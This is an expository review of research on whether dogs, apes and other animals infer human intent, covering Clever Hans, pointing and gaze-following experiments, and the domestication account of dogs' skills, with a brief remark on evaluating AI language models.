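# Does inferring human intent require humanlike cognition? Evidence from dogs, apes and other animals, and what it implies for AI

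## What it means to infer intent, and how it is tested without words

Inferring intent means working out what someone is trying to do from what they do. Suppose a woman kneels behind two upside-down cups, points at the left one and lowers her hand, and a dog walks to that cup and finds cheese under it. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether a dog that does this has understood the person pointing, although most people watching would say it had. They disagree because at least three different processes in the dog could lead it to the left cup.

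The dog may be following a cue. It may go left because outstretched arms have often come before food, or because the movement draws its attention that way. It would then need no idea of what the woman wants, and a moving wooden arm might work as well as hers. The dog may instead recognise the woman's goal of getting it to the left cup. If so, it should also respond when she shows that goal in a way it has never seen, such as nudging the cup with her foot. Or the dog may represent what the woman knows and wants. It would understand that she saw where the cheese went, that it did not, and that she wants it to have the cheese. It should then trust her less if she was out of the room when someone else hid the food.

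In the basic version of the scene, all of these dogs go to the left cup. Researchers cannot ask a dog how it chose, so they change the scene so that the possible explanations predict different behaviour.

### Goals, intentions and theory of mind

Everyday English hardly separates goals from intentions, but research on inferring intent mostly does, along lines that Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) set out in *Understanding and sharing intentions*. A goal is the outcome someone aims at, such as an open box. An intention is a plan of action someone adopts to reach the goal, such as cutting the box open with scissors. Because the intention includes the goal, the same movement can be a different act when the goal is different. For example, a man cutting up a box may be opening it or making kindling.

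Tomasello and colleagues compare intentional action to a thermostat, which has a set temperature, a way to heat or cool the room, and a sensor to compare the room with the setting. A person who wants a box open likewise acts, checks the result and carries on until the box is open. The attempt may succeed or fail, or an accident may produce a result the person didn't intend. Failures and accidents are useful to experimenters because when a person succeeds, the result matches what he wanted, and an observer who responds correctly may have registered only the result.

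Two complications recur. First, one goal can serve another. Someone turns a key to open a box, and opens the box to get a birthday present. The woman with the cups wants the dog to go left, perhaps because she is collecting data, and the dog can be right about her immediate goal without knowing the further one. Second, a goal can include the action itself. A child with new scissors may want the box open, or may want to cut it open herself. We can find out which by opening it before she does and seeing whether she is pleased.

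An observer may grasp more or less of all this. One that sees only that people move by themselves can predict familiar routines and little else. If it also sees that they pursue goals and keep trying after a failure, it can predict what they will do in some situations it has never met, and it can predict a good deal more once it sees that they choose between plans for reasons. (Computer scientists have a formal version of this kind of reasoning, inverse planning, which works back from an action to the goal that would make it a sensible choice.)

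Theory of mind is the broader term for the ability to attribute mental states such as desires, knowledge and beliefs to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The phrase comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes predictions possible. They thought purpose or intention was the state that people attribute most widely.

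Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the bars or blocked by a box. They then offered her two photographs, one showing a solution, such as the person stepping onto a box. They reasoned that an animal who reliably picks the solution has seen the tape as a problem, and that the tape shows a problem only if the person wants something. They also took seriously the possibility that she was completing a sequence she knew from her own life. In a review thirty years later, *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello (2008) remark that the original study was about goals. That seems right, since an ape can choose the photograph of the person on the box without considering what the person knows or believes.

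### Two meanings of "humanlike"

"Humanlike cognition" can mean using the same internal processes as a human mind, or having an accurate model of human minds, whatever processes are used to build and run it. A good beekeeper, for example, has an accurate model of bees without thinking like a bee. The difference is easy to miss because people tend to have both when they think about other people.

Premack and Woodruff came close to this distinction when they discussed what they called empathy. Suppose Sarah recognises what the person on the tape wants, imagines herself in his place, and picks what she would do there. She can do this without considering what he knows, and the method works to the extent that the two of them are alike. In one problem, heavy cement blocks weighed down a box that was in the way. Premack and Woodruff comment that a chimpanzee is so strong that she may see no need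 to take the blocks off before moving the box, whereas a person would have to. An ape who reasons from her own case would therefore make the same mistake about people every time she faced this problem. To check for this kind of reasoning, they proposed changing the actor. If the ape's choices stay the same whoever is on the tape, she is probably choosing what she would do herself.

Whether inferring intent requires humanlike cognition depends on what "humanlike" means. If it refers to internal processes, a single mind that infers intent through different processes is enough to show that the answer is no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives flight as an example of separate lineages arriving at the same function, since bats, birds and insects all fly on wings with quite different structures. Reading intentions could be similar. If "humanlike" refers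 to an accurate model of people, the answer may well be a partial yes, depending on how much of a model each task needs. Going where people point may take very little. To predict that a man will look for his keys in the drawer where he wrongly thinks he left them, an observer seems to need some record of what the man thinks, or something that serves the same function.

The question arises for AI systems because people give them instructions that leave much of the purpose unsaid. These systems don't have bodies like ours or share ancestors with us, so we can't assume, as we might with an ape, that similar behaviour comes from similar processes. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (2025) is about testing large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It recommends the label "functional theory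 of mind" for a system that passes the behavioural tests when we don't know how it does so.

### The horse that read his questioners

Animals can also pass a test in ways the experimenter has not thought of. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 seemed able to read, do sums and name musical notes, answering by tapping a hoof. There was no trickery, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, who had taught him, believed in his abilities.

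In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Pfungst describes testing the horse Hans in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. In one condition the questioner knew the answer, and in the other nobody present did. Pfungst alternated the two so that fatigue could not explain the failures. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests if the questioner did not. When shown an 8 that no person could see, he tapped 14. For the arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the problems and knew the sums, he got 29 of 31 right.

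Hans therefore depended on something in the people around him. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and found that he answered correctly 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. Hans tried hard to get the questioner back into view. Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Questioners made these movements involuntarily. Once Pfungst knew the signs, he could make Hans tap as he pleased by giving them on purpose, and onlookers who didn't know what to look for never noticed.

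Hans was very good at reading people. He had learned which of their movements came before a piece of bread or carrot, so he could answer correctly as long as someone he could see knew the answer. He did not need to understand that anyone wanted a number. Pfungst could show this only by testing Hans with questioners who did not know the answer.

Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, draws a rule from the episode that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. One person can prepare the trial without seeing what the animal does, while another watches the animal without knowing what it should do. In Premack and Woodruff's study, Sarah's trainer gave her the photographs in a box and left the room until Sarah rang a bell. Beran criticizes papers whose only safeguard is a statement that the experimenter looked straight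 ahead and gave no feedback. Pfungst's questioners could have sincerely said the same, because they did not know they were cueing the horse.

### Three tests without words

The example of the dog and two cups comes from the object-choice task, in which an experimenter hides food in one of two or more containers and a person gestures to show which one. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that laboratories in eight countries ran using the same protocol. The dog first practises with cups that it can see the experimenter bait. In the test, she baits one cup behind a screen, moves the cups to either side of her, points across her body at the baited cup for two seconds and withdraws her hand. A handler then lets the dog go.

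A dog that chooses at random will be right half the time with two cups and a third of the time with three. Over eight trials with two cups, a guessing dog has about one chance in seven of getting six or more right, and about one in 28 of getting seven or more. Because a single dog can score well by luck in such a short test, researchers rely on averages over many dogs. They also bait the left and right cups equally often, so that a dog that always goes left scores no better than a guesser.

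A dog might find the food by smell rather than by following the gesture. To control for this, experimenters rub food on both cups or run extra trials in which nobody points, where a dog that had been relying on the gesture should do no better than chance. But Bergquist and Horowitz (2026), in *From Control to Clue*, cite a review of 481 studies of dog cognition from 2008 to 2018, of which only 56 explicitly mentioned any control for odour.

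The Clever Hans problem is harder to remove because the human gesture is what is being studied, so a person has to be present. Experimenters can control the owner, who usually sits behind the dog and holds it. Bergquist and Horowitz had owners wear dark glasses. In *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012) blindfolded one group of owners and gave them earphones, and told other groups different things about which pot their dog should choose. Both pots in fact held food on every trial. If owners influenced their dogs, the dogs' choices would differ between groups.

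Even with every control in place, success shows only that the animal used the gesture. To find out whether dogs interpret pointing as a message, Espinosa and colleagues compared two ways of pointing. In one, the experimenter looked at the dog and called its name. These are ostensive cues, which signal that a message is meant for the receiver. In the other, she looked at the floor and cleared her throat. A dog that has only learned to link pointing arms with food should follow both equally.

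The unwilling–unable test deals with purpose more directly. A person either withholds food on purpose or tries to hand it over and fails, and the animal goes without either way. Call, Hare and colleagues used it with chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. In the dog version by Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), *Unwilling or unable?*, the experimenter sits behind a transparent panel and brings a slice of sausage up to a hole in it. She then snatches the slice back to tease the dog, clumsily drops it so that it rolls away on her side, or pushes it against a clear sheet covering the hole. Each trial lasts thirty seconds.

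The experimenters compare each dog with itself across the conditions, because the test has no correct choice and so no chance level. They measure how long the dog stays away from the panel, whether it looks away, and how long it sits or lies down. The reasoning is that someone who tried and failed may well succeed next time and is worth waiting for, while someone who is teasing is not. Völter and colleagues used the same experimenter throughout, who kept a neutral face and said nothing, and they varied the order of the conditions between dogs. This partly corrected an earlier study in which the experimenter said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when dropping the food, sounds whose meaning a pet dog may have learned at home. The movements still have to differ somewhat for a dog to tell teasing from clumsiness, so a sceptic can always argue that the dogs are responding to the movements rather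 than the intent.

Looking tests need no training or reward. In a design that Amanda Woodward devised for human infants and others have since used with dogs, a hand repeatedly reaches for one of two objects until the observer is used to it. The experimenter then swaps the objects. On some trials the hand takes its old path, which now leads to the other object, and on others it takes a new path to the original object. Observers tend to look longer at what they did not expect, so longer looking when the hand reaches for the other object suggests that they had connected the reach with its target. As a control, a lifeless object such as a box makes the same movements, and the difference in looking time should disappear if the observer credits only living agents with goals. Even when the results fit this pattern, Tomasello and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation. The observer may just expect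 people to keep dealing with the same object, without understanding that people check their progress towards a goal.

An anticipatory-looking test records where the observer looks before a person acts. If a man is about to search one of two boxes, the observer's first glance would land on each box half the time by chance, so consistently looking at one box first counts as a prediction. Experimenters can let the observer see something the man misses, so that he is likely to search a box that doesn't contain the object. They also have to vary which box that is and which box was used last, because observers tend to look at whatever moved most recently.

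No single experiment of these kinds settles what the animal is thinking. Call and Tomasello, who think that chimpanzees understand goals, grant that for almost any single result a critic can propose a behaviour rule, a learned or inborn link between a visible cue and what usually follows it. One response is to collect many different tests and see whether the same rule can explain them all. Another is to study an animal's errors and biases as closely as its successes, an approach called "signature testing" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits to Alex Taylor and colleagues. An ape who reasons from her own strength and an ape who follows a rule about boxes may both pick the right photograph, but they should make mistakes on different problems.

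## Following a point or a gaze: what animals use and what they miss

To follow a person's gesture, an animal has to notice it, take it as meant for itself, trace it from the hand or eyes to a place in the room, and then go there. The animal can fail at any of these steps, but the object-choice task records only the last. A dog that chooses the wrong cup because it never looked up gets the same score as a dog that followed the finger to the right cup with its eyes and then walked to the other one, so researchers have looked for ways to observe the earlier steps separately.

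### Noticing the gesture

The most direct evidence on dogs comes from a 2025 study in Vienna, *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*. Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues fitted twenty pet dogs with goggles that carried two cameras, one aimed at the dog's right eye and the other at the scene in front of it. The experimenter knelt behind two covered bowls, looked at the dog and called its name. She then either pointed at the baited bowl with the nearer arm for three seconds, looked at it, did both together, pretended to throw a ball towards it, or just kept looking at the dog.

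The dogs chose the baited bowl 72% of the time when she pointed and looked, 64% when she only pointed and 57% when she only looked. They chose correctly 50% of the time after the fake throw and 42% with no cue. They did reliably better than chance only when she pointed, whether or not she also looked.

The eye recordings help explain these scores. When the experimenter only looked at a bowl, the dogs mostly kept watching her face. The fake throw shifted their gaze toward the correct side about as far as pointing did, but they seldom looked at the bowl itself. When she pointed, they more often looked from her hand to the bowl, especially if she was looking at it too. When a dog looked at the correct bowl before being released, it chose that bowl 72% of the time, compared with 54% when it had not looked.

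Völter and colleagues take the contrast between the point and the throw as a sign that dogs are sensitive to what a point refers to. But the pointing hand stayed within 30 cm of the bowl for three seconds, while the throwing hand went straight back behind the experimenter, so what the gesture referred to was not the only difference. The team also offers a simple reason why the added look might help. If a person stares at a dog while pointing, the dog may keep watching her face until she looks away.

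Tests of dogs without owners gave similar results. For *Assessing Gaze and Pointing*, Nandi, Roy and colleagues (2025) approached 352 free-ranging dogs on the streets of West Bengal, and 274 completed the test. An experimenter stood behind two bowls and held her pose until the dog chose one. Each dog made one scored choice. When she pointed and looked at the same bowl, the dogs chose it more often than chance. When she only pointed, only looked, or pointed at one bowl and looked at the other, their choices did not differ reliably from chance. Anxious dogs took longer to approach than friendly ones but were no less accurate.

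The data from Nandi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that these dogs need both signals. Their test statistics correspond to 37 of 50 dogs choosing the indicated bowl when given both signals, 30 of 50 with the point alone and 31 of 50 with the look alone. With one choice from each of 50 dogs, a 60% success rate could reflect luck or a modest skill. The difference between both signals and the point alone was also not statistically significant.

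### Taking it as addressed to oneself

*How dogs know when communication is intended for them* (Kaminski, Schulz and Tomasello, 2012) tested whether dogs can distinguish pointing meant for them from similar arm movements that are not. With 26 pet dogs, the experimenter either made eye contact and pointed across her body at the baited cup, or stretched out her arm and finger in the same way while pretending to check her watch. The dogs followed the real point above chance but did not follow the watch-checking arm. This counts against the idea that dogs will follow any outstretched arm to the nearest cup. But the two conditions differed in more than eye contact, since the experimenter also looked back and forth between the dog and the cup when she pointed, and between her watch and a wall clock when she pretended to check the time.

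In further experiments, Kaminski and colleagues had the experimenter turn her back. Dogs still followed her point about 68% of the time when she called their name in a high-pitched voice, and did just as well when she called another name, "Franzi". Eye contact seems to help, but dogs can follow a point without it, and they may be responding to the pitch of the voice.

In 2015, Tauzin and colleagues varied when an experimenter addressed dogs. The dogs followed her point if she addressed them before it, but performed at chance if she addressed them afterwards. They also found that clapping before the point seemed to help. A clap doesn't indicate who a message is for, so perhaps eye contact and a friendly voice only make the dog pay attention.

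Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of ostensive cues on a much larger scale in *ManyDogs 1*. A pilot with 61 dogs had looked promising. The dogs were right 60% of the time when the experimenter first called their name and 53% of the time, not reliably above chance, when she cleared her throat instead. Twenty sites then tested 704 dogs with the same protocol. The analysis covered 455 of them and left out 249, nearly all because they did not finish the trials.

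These dogs chose correctly 53% of the time with ostensive cues and 52% without. The difference is not significant, and only one of the twenty sites found any difference. Because the sample was so large, both figures are significantly above the 50% expected by chance, but the average dog made less than half a correct choice more than chance over sixteen test trials. When nobody pointed, the dogs scored 51%, so they were not finding the food by smell.

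Many of the dogs seem to have settled on one side. Some 78% favoured the left or the right cup by more than 10% above chance, and a dog that always chose the same side would still be right on half the trials. Individual scores were also unstable. If dogs differed consistently in how well they followed points, those that did well on the odd-numbered trials should have done well on the even-numbered ones, but the correlation was only 0.07. The correlation between the two pointing conditions was higher but still weak, at 0.26.

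The study's one notable lapse was that handlers at twelve of the twenty sites kept their eyes open while the experimenter hid the food and pointed, although they were supposed to close them. This seems to have had little effect on the results. If handlers had given the answer away, scores would have been higher at the sites where they could have seen the food, but dogs scored no differently there.

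Espinosa and colleagues rightly did not conclude from the equal scores that dogs have only learned to link pointing with food. A strong link of that kind should have made the dogs follow the point well in both conditions, and they hardly followed it in either. Because they followed it too rarely for an ostensive cue to show much effect, the study doesn't refute Kaminski's or Tauzin's results either. It does cast doubt on the common assumption that pet dogs will follow almost any human point.

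The choice of gesture may be part of the reason. The experimenter sat back on her legs and pointed briefly across her body. Dogs attend mainly to body parts that stick out, and an arm across the torso sticks out less than one stretched to the side. The movement was also small and close to the floor, and once the hand was back in place, the dog had to remember where it had been. Espinosa and colleagues suspect that the gesture was not conspicuous enough, and compare it with similar gestures in earlier studies, including those led by Lakatos and by Pongrácz.

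| Study | Dogs | Gesture | Fingertip to cup | Did the experimenter look at the cup? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa and colleagues, main study | 455 | across the body, 2 seconds | 30 cm | no | 53% |
| The same, pilot | 61 | across the body, 2 seconds | 30 cm | no | 60% |
| Kaminski and colleagues | 26 | across the body, about 3 seconds | 50 cm | yes | about 72% |
| Lakatos's group | 15 | across the body, 1 second | 120 cm | no | over 70% |
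| Pongrácz's group | 46 | across the body, 1 second | 120 cm | no | 69% |
| Völter and colleagues, point only | 20 | nearer arm, 3 seconds | 15–30 cm | no | 64% |

No single feature explains the low score. Dogs in the eye-tracking study reached 64% with a same-side point, although the experimenter also knelt. Dogs in Lakatos's and Pongrácz's studies did well with a cross-body point that was shorter and further from the cup. The features may lower scores more in combination, but dogs in the pilot scored 60% with the same combination.

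Factors other than the gesture probably explain part of the result. Several sites reported that dogs arrived more anxious than before the pandemic, and a third of the dogs did not finish, whereas few dropped out of the earlier studies. The earlier figures may also be too high, because journals tend to publish small studies when they find an effect. Espinosa and colleagues committed to their methods and analysis in advance. They cite a comparison in psychology in which 44% of studies preregistered like this confirmed their hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary studies.

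### Extending it to a place

An animal that notices someone pointing still has to work out what the person is pointing at. The simplest method is to go to whatever is nearest the hand, which works when the finger nearly touches the target. An experimenter can test whether an animal does this by moving the hand away from the target or by standing closer to the wrong object.

*The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* describes such a test with seven chimpanzees that Povinelli's group had trained to find food by following a pointing hand. Once the apes were nearly perfect, the experimenters moved the hand further from the box, and five of the seven did no better than chance. When the experimenter sat closer to the wrong box while pointing at the right one, all seven chose the wrong box. Three-year-old children chose correctly from the first trial onward. The chimpanzees' errors are more informative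 than their earlier success because apes that merely found distant points confusing would have guessed, rather than consistently choosing the box nearer the experimenter.

Dogs pass a similar test. *Do dogs get the point?* (Kaminski and Nitzschner, 2013) reviews experiments in which dogs followed a person's point even when the person stood behind the empty cup or walked away from the correct cup while pointing at it. Dogs ignored a pointing wooden stick, though, so their skill isn't a general ability to extend lines through space.

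In a harder version of the test, the target is out of sight. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* (2012), Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues placed pairs of objects behind 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees and pointed at the one they wanted the animal to fetch. To choose correctly, the animal had to turn its back on the pointing hand and remember where it had pointed. The dogs managed this, but the chimpanzees ignored the point when they chose. Not everyone accepts that apes are so limited, and *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?* offers new data and another interpretation. Apes that people have raised or worked with closely tend to do better in such tests.

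In other species, the results depend heavily on how conspicuous the gesture is. According to Kaminski and Nitzschner, goats and horses can use a moving point or a tap on the container but have trouble when the arm is already in place and stays still. Some cats follow points, but they were heavily selected in a preliminary test. Domestic ferrets follow points, but their wild relatives do not, even after close contact with people. Seals and dolphins trained for public shows have some success, which Kaminski and Nitzschner attribute to years of rewards for going where the hand is. Elephants may be an exception among animals not bred to live with people. Anna Smet and Richard Byrne tested eleven captive African elephants, which followed a person's point to the correct bucket about two-thirds of the time.

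People also make mistakes at this step. Oliver Herbort and Wilfried Kunde have found that a person pointing at something far away usually puts the fingertip on the line between eye and target, while an onlooker extends the line of the arm and finger. The arm starts at the shoulder, which is lower than the eye, so its line tends to pass above the target and the onlooker tends to guess too high. The error makes no difference with two cups a metre apart, but it is consistent, and it occurs even though both people have human minds, because they use different rules.

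### Acting on it

Apes often look where a person points and then choose something else. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, tested twenty chimpanzees and twenty bonobos at African sanctuaries. The experimenter laid a piece of banana on each side of a table and held his outstretched hand about 5 cm from one of them. He had earlier been generous with food to half the apes, and they could have the piece he indicated. The other apes had earlier seen him pull food out of reach, and for them the indicated piece was off limits. He withdrew the table if they reached for it but let them eat the other piece.

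With the helpful gesture, the apes chose correctly 69% of the time. With the prohibitive one, they chose correctly only 42% of the time, worse than chance, because they kept reaching for the piece beside his hand. They improved from 36% in the first session to 48% in the second but never got above chance. In both conditions, the apes whose eyes the cameras could capture looked first at the indicated piece about nine times in ten.

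MacLean and Hare then hid the food under one of two bowls and gave only the helpful gesture. The apes again looked first at the correct side on 89% of trials, but chose it on only 73%. On the remaining trials, they evidently had no difficulty noticing the gesture or finding its target. MacLean and Hare see this as some support for the view that apes follow the direction of a gesture more readily than they understand why someone is making it.

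Even the 73% may overstate what the apes understood, since a hand so close to the food draws attention to the food. When the experimenter's finger was 25 cm away, success with the helpful gesture fell to 57%. When he pointed from the middle of his chest, it fell to 49%, even though he also looked back and forth between the ape and the food. In these versions, nobody could reliably judge where the apes were looking, so the apes may have failed at a step before understanding the gesture.

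An older experiment seems to show the reverse. In *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, Herrmann and Tomasello (2006) gave ten chimpanzees and two bonobos either a friendly point at the baited cup or a raised palm towards it with a firm "No, don't take this one." The apes found the food 56% of the time after the friendly point, no better than chance, and 69% after the prohibition. Herrmann and Tomasello argue that apes expect competition over food, so they can infer that a guarded cup has something in it but don't consider that someone might want to help them find it.

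The prohibitions in the two studies required opposite responses. In Herrmann and Tomasello's version, the arm was directed at the food, so an ape could find it by disobeying. In MacLean and Hare's version, the arm was directed at the piece the ape had to avoid, so the ape had to turn away from what it had just looked at. Apes that tend to go where a hand directs their attention would do well in the earlier version and badly in the later one. That tendency doesn't explain why apes failed to use the friendly point in 2006, when the arm was just as far from the cup. The competitive explanation does, but it wrongly predicts that apes would also cope with the later prohibition. Experience could account for part of the difference, since most of the sanctuary apes had human surrogate mothers when they were young and had taken part in pointing tasks before.

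Not all children in Herrmann and Tomasello's study succeeded with the helpful point. The 18-month-olds showed the same pattern as the apes, while the 24-month-olds did better with the helpful point than with the prohibition. Infants use a point at 14 months in simpler hiding games, so the age at which humans succeed also depends on the procedure.

### Information or an order

A dog that follows a point to the correct cup might have taken the point as information, roughly "the food is there", or as an order, roughly "go there".

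A dog that takes a point as information should use it even when it is meant for somebody else, while a dog that takes it as an order should follow only points meant for it. Kaminski and colleagues tested this by having an experimenter point out food either to the dog or to a person sitting beside her. Dogs chose correctly 79% of the time when she addressed them and 65% when she addressed the other person. In a similar test, 18-month-old children do equally well either way. The dogs' 65% was still clearly above chance, although Kaminski and Nitzschner later described them as not using gestures directed at a third person. The lower score could also arise if dogs pay less attention when nobody is looking at them.

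Researchers have also tested whether dogs follow a point that they have reason to think is wrong. In a study by Szetei and colleagues, dogs could sniff both containers before choosing, and in 79% of cases they still followed a person's point to the empty one. Kaminski and Nitzschner count this as obedience. It could equally be trust, since a dog that takes the point as information may trust the person more than its own sense of smell. The 2020 review *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* describes an experiment that counts against obedience. Dogs ignored a point when they had better information of their own, and they followed children as often as adults. If they were obeying, we would expect them to follow adults more often.

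Tauzin's group tested whether dogs take pointing to indicate a place or an object. An experimenter pointed at one of two toys and then swapped them, and the dogs tended to go to the place she had pointed at, where the other toy now lay. This is consistent with dogs taking the gesture as an order to go somewhere or as information about a location, which is what a dog usually needs from a point. The result therefore mainly shows that dogs do not treat the gesture as referring to a particular object.

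Scheider, Grassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice*, found signs that dogs expect to find something where a person points. The dogs searched the spot for longer after a point than without one, and longer still if they had previously found food in that setting. They also searched more when the person used a high, informative tone than a low, commanding one. If dogs took every point as a command, they should have searched just as readily when the tone was commanding, although a high voice may simply excite them more.

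ManyDogs 1 included a modest test of the hypothesis that dogs treat points as orders. If they do, dogs whose owners rate them as more trainable should follow points better. Trainability made no difference, but scores were so close to chance that it could hardly have made one.

The results don't fit very well with the idea that dogs treat a point purely as an order, but they also don't show that dogs think the person is sharing knowledge. A dog might treat a point as a direction to go somewhere and also expect to find something there. Kaminski and Nitzschner suggest that domestication may have made dogs ready to take instruction from people in response to signals such as eye contact and a high voice, and that this would work without any idea of what the person knows. Such a dog would be useful to a shepherd, but it would predictably make the mistakes of going where a mistaken person sends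 it and ignoring a useful point because the person was talking to someone else.

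## Where the skill comes from: domestication, rearing and learning

A pet dog might follow a pointing gesture because its ancestors evolved alongside people, or because it has spent its life watching hands that hold food. Nearly every pet dog has both histories, so researchers have tested animals that have only one, such as hand-raised wolves, dogs with little human contact, and foxes bred for tameness. If dogs need an inherited mechanism to read human gestures, other minds may need something similar, but if any animal can learn to read them once it is calm enough to watch people, the skill requires much less.

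### What each account predicts

Brian Hare, Michael Tomasello and two colleagues set out three explanations in 2002. Dogs might have inherited the skill from wolves, which hunt in packs and have to keep track of each other and their prey. If so, wolves should read people about as well as dogs do. Each dog might instead learn the skill by living with people, in which case puppies would be poor at it and dogs with more human contact would be better. Hare's team favoured the third explanation, the domestication hypothesis, in which the skill evolved as dogs were domesticated. Dogs should then do better than wolves even when people have raised both, and puppies should do well however little human contact they have had.

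Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs?*, argue that domestication is neither necessary nor sufficient for the skill. They distinguish domestication, which changes a population over generations, from taming, which changes one animal during its life. A wolf that keepers have raised from birth may be tame but not domesticated. By a figure they cite, about three-quarters of the world's dogs, though domesticated, are feral or untamed, and these dogs usually respond to human attention with fear or aggression, if they respond at all.

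Udell and colleagues propose the two-stage hypothesis. To follow human pointing, an animal must come to accept humans as social companions, which happens early in life, and must learn by ordinary conditioning that following human limbs leads to rewards. Udell and colleagues don't deny that domestication affects behaviour, and it could well make the early acceptance easier. But their hypothesis applies to any species, so a wolf that goes through both stages should follow points, and a dog that misses either should not.

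The domestication hypothesis also has two versions. Dogs that understood gestures might have been more useful to people and so left more offspring. Alternatively, selection for friendliness alone could have produced the skill as a by-product. Suppose wolves could already use the movements of other wolves to find things. A frightened wolf keeps its distance from people and watches for danger, so it has little chance to use this ability with them. If the calmest animals in each generation breed, their descendants will stay near people and look at them, which will let them use the ability with humans and give them more opportunities to learn.

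Hare and Tomasello moved towards this version in *Human-like social skills in dogs?* (2005), which attributes the change to selection on the systems behind fear and aggression. They also suggested that something similar happened in human evolution, citing the difference in temperament between chimpanzees and people. Hare (2017) develops this idea and describes dogs as wolves prepared for cooperative communication.

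"Self-domestication" can refer to this claim about humans or to a claim about how dogs began. The claim about dogs is that the wolves least afraid of people scavenged around human settlements and did better than shyer wolves, before anyone bred them on purpose. Boada and Wirobski, in *Human-directed sociability in the domestic dog*, report growing doubts about this account, based on what researchers know about hunter-gatherers and wolf behaviour. The main alternative is that people adopted wolf pups and kept the tamest. Both accounts end with friendlier animals, so the by-product explanation doesn't depend on which is right. Co-evolution is a stronger claim because it requires that humans also changed in response to dogs, which experiments on how dogs follow gestures can't test.

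| Account | Wolves that people have raised | Dogs with little human contact | Foxes bred only for tameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from wolves | as good as dogs | good | no better than other foxes |
| Domestication, through selection for reading gestures | worse than dogs | good | no better than other foxes |
| Domestication, as a by-product of friendliness | worse than dogs | good | better than other foxes |
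| Two-stage hypothesis | as good as dogs, given early contact and time to learn | poor | better, if they accept people more readily |

The by-product version and the two-stage hypothesis are more similar than their supporters' arguments suggest. The main difference is whether a friendly animal still has to learn what human hand gestures mean.

### Young wolves and puppies

In the 2002 experiments, Hare's team had seven adult wolves and seven adult dogs choose between two bowls after a person pointed at the correct one, pointed and looked at it, or tapped it while looking. The dogs did better with all three gestures, and each dog scored above chance on at least one. No individual wolf scored above chance on any gesture, although the wolves as a group could use the point combined with a look. The wolves were just as good as the dogs at remembering where they had seen someone put food.

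The same team tested 32 puppies aged between 9 and 26 weeks. Some lived with families, and others lived in kennels and saw people for only a few minutes a day. Neither age nor upbringing made a detectable difference. Individual results for the point combined with a look are available for only six puppies from each background. Three family puppies and five kennel puppies scored above chance. These groups are too small to rule out a substantial effect of upbringing.

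Hannah Salomons, Hare and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2021, with 44 dog and 37 wolf puppies aged 5 to 18 weeks. According to Scientific American's *Wolves Raised by Humans Can’t Understand People like Dogs Can*, the wolves had far more human contact. Handlers took them from their mothers at 10 or 11 days old and stayed with them around the clock, sleeping beside them. The dogs were still with their mothers and met people only occasionally.

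Dog puppies chose the bowl with food about 78% of the time when a person pointed at it, and wolf puppies 62%. When the person put a marker beside the bowl instead, the figures were 78% and 57%. Seventeen of 31 dog puppies individually scored above chance, but none of 26 wolf puppies did. The researchers checked that the puppies were not finding the food by smell. Scientific American writes that the dogs were twice as likely to understand where to go, which is true of the odds for pointing (about 3.5 to 1 against 1.6 to 1) but overstates the gap in percentages.

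The wolves did as well as the dogs on tests of memory and impulse control, so the dogs were not simply cleverer or better behaved. Long experience with pointing hands also can't easily explain the marker result, although putting something down beside a bowl does draw attention to that bowl.

This is the best evidence that dogs and wolves start out differently. If human contact were all that mattered, the wolves should have done better than the dogs. It is weaker evidence against the two-stage hypothesis, which also requires the animal to accept people. The dog puppies were 30 times more likely to approach a stranger and made much more eye contact. Salomons says the wolf puppies could take hours to come out and sniff someone new. Their good memory scores suggest they were not too nervous to be tested at all, but an animal can do a memory test by watching the food and largely ignoring the person.

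Angie Johnston, a dog researcher who was not involved in the study, asked whether the difference was partly due to the choice of dogs. They were Labradors, golden retrievers and crosses of the two, in training as service dogs, and breeders had probably favoured helpful animals for many generations. Salomons replied that earlier studies had found no large difference in ability between service dogs and household pets. That answers part of the objection, but many household pets also come from breeds developed to work with people. A Hungarian team found in another study that breeds which work in sight of a person, such as sheepdogs and gun dogs, follow pointing better than breeds that work more independently, such as hounds and sled dogs.

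### What grown wolves can do

Tests on puppies can show which species has an early advantage, but not whether wolves catch up later. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Győri and colleagues, 2009) reports tests of hand-raised wolves and dogs at three ages. The experimenter made eye contact, pointed for one second and withdrew her hand before the handler released the animal.

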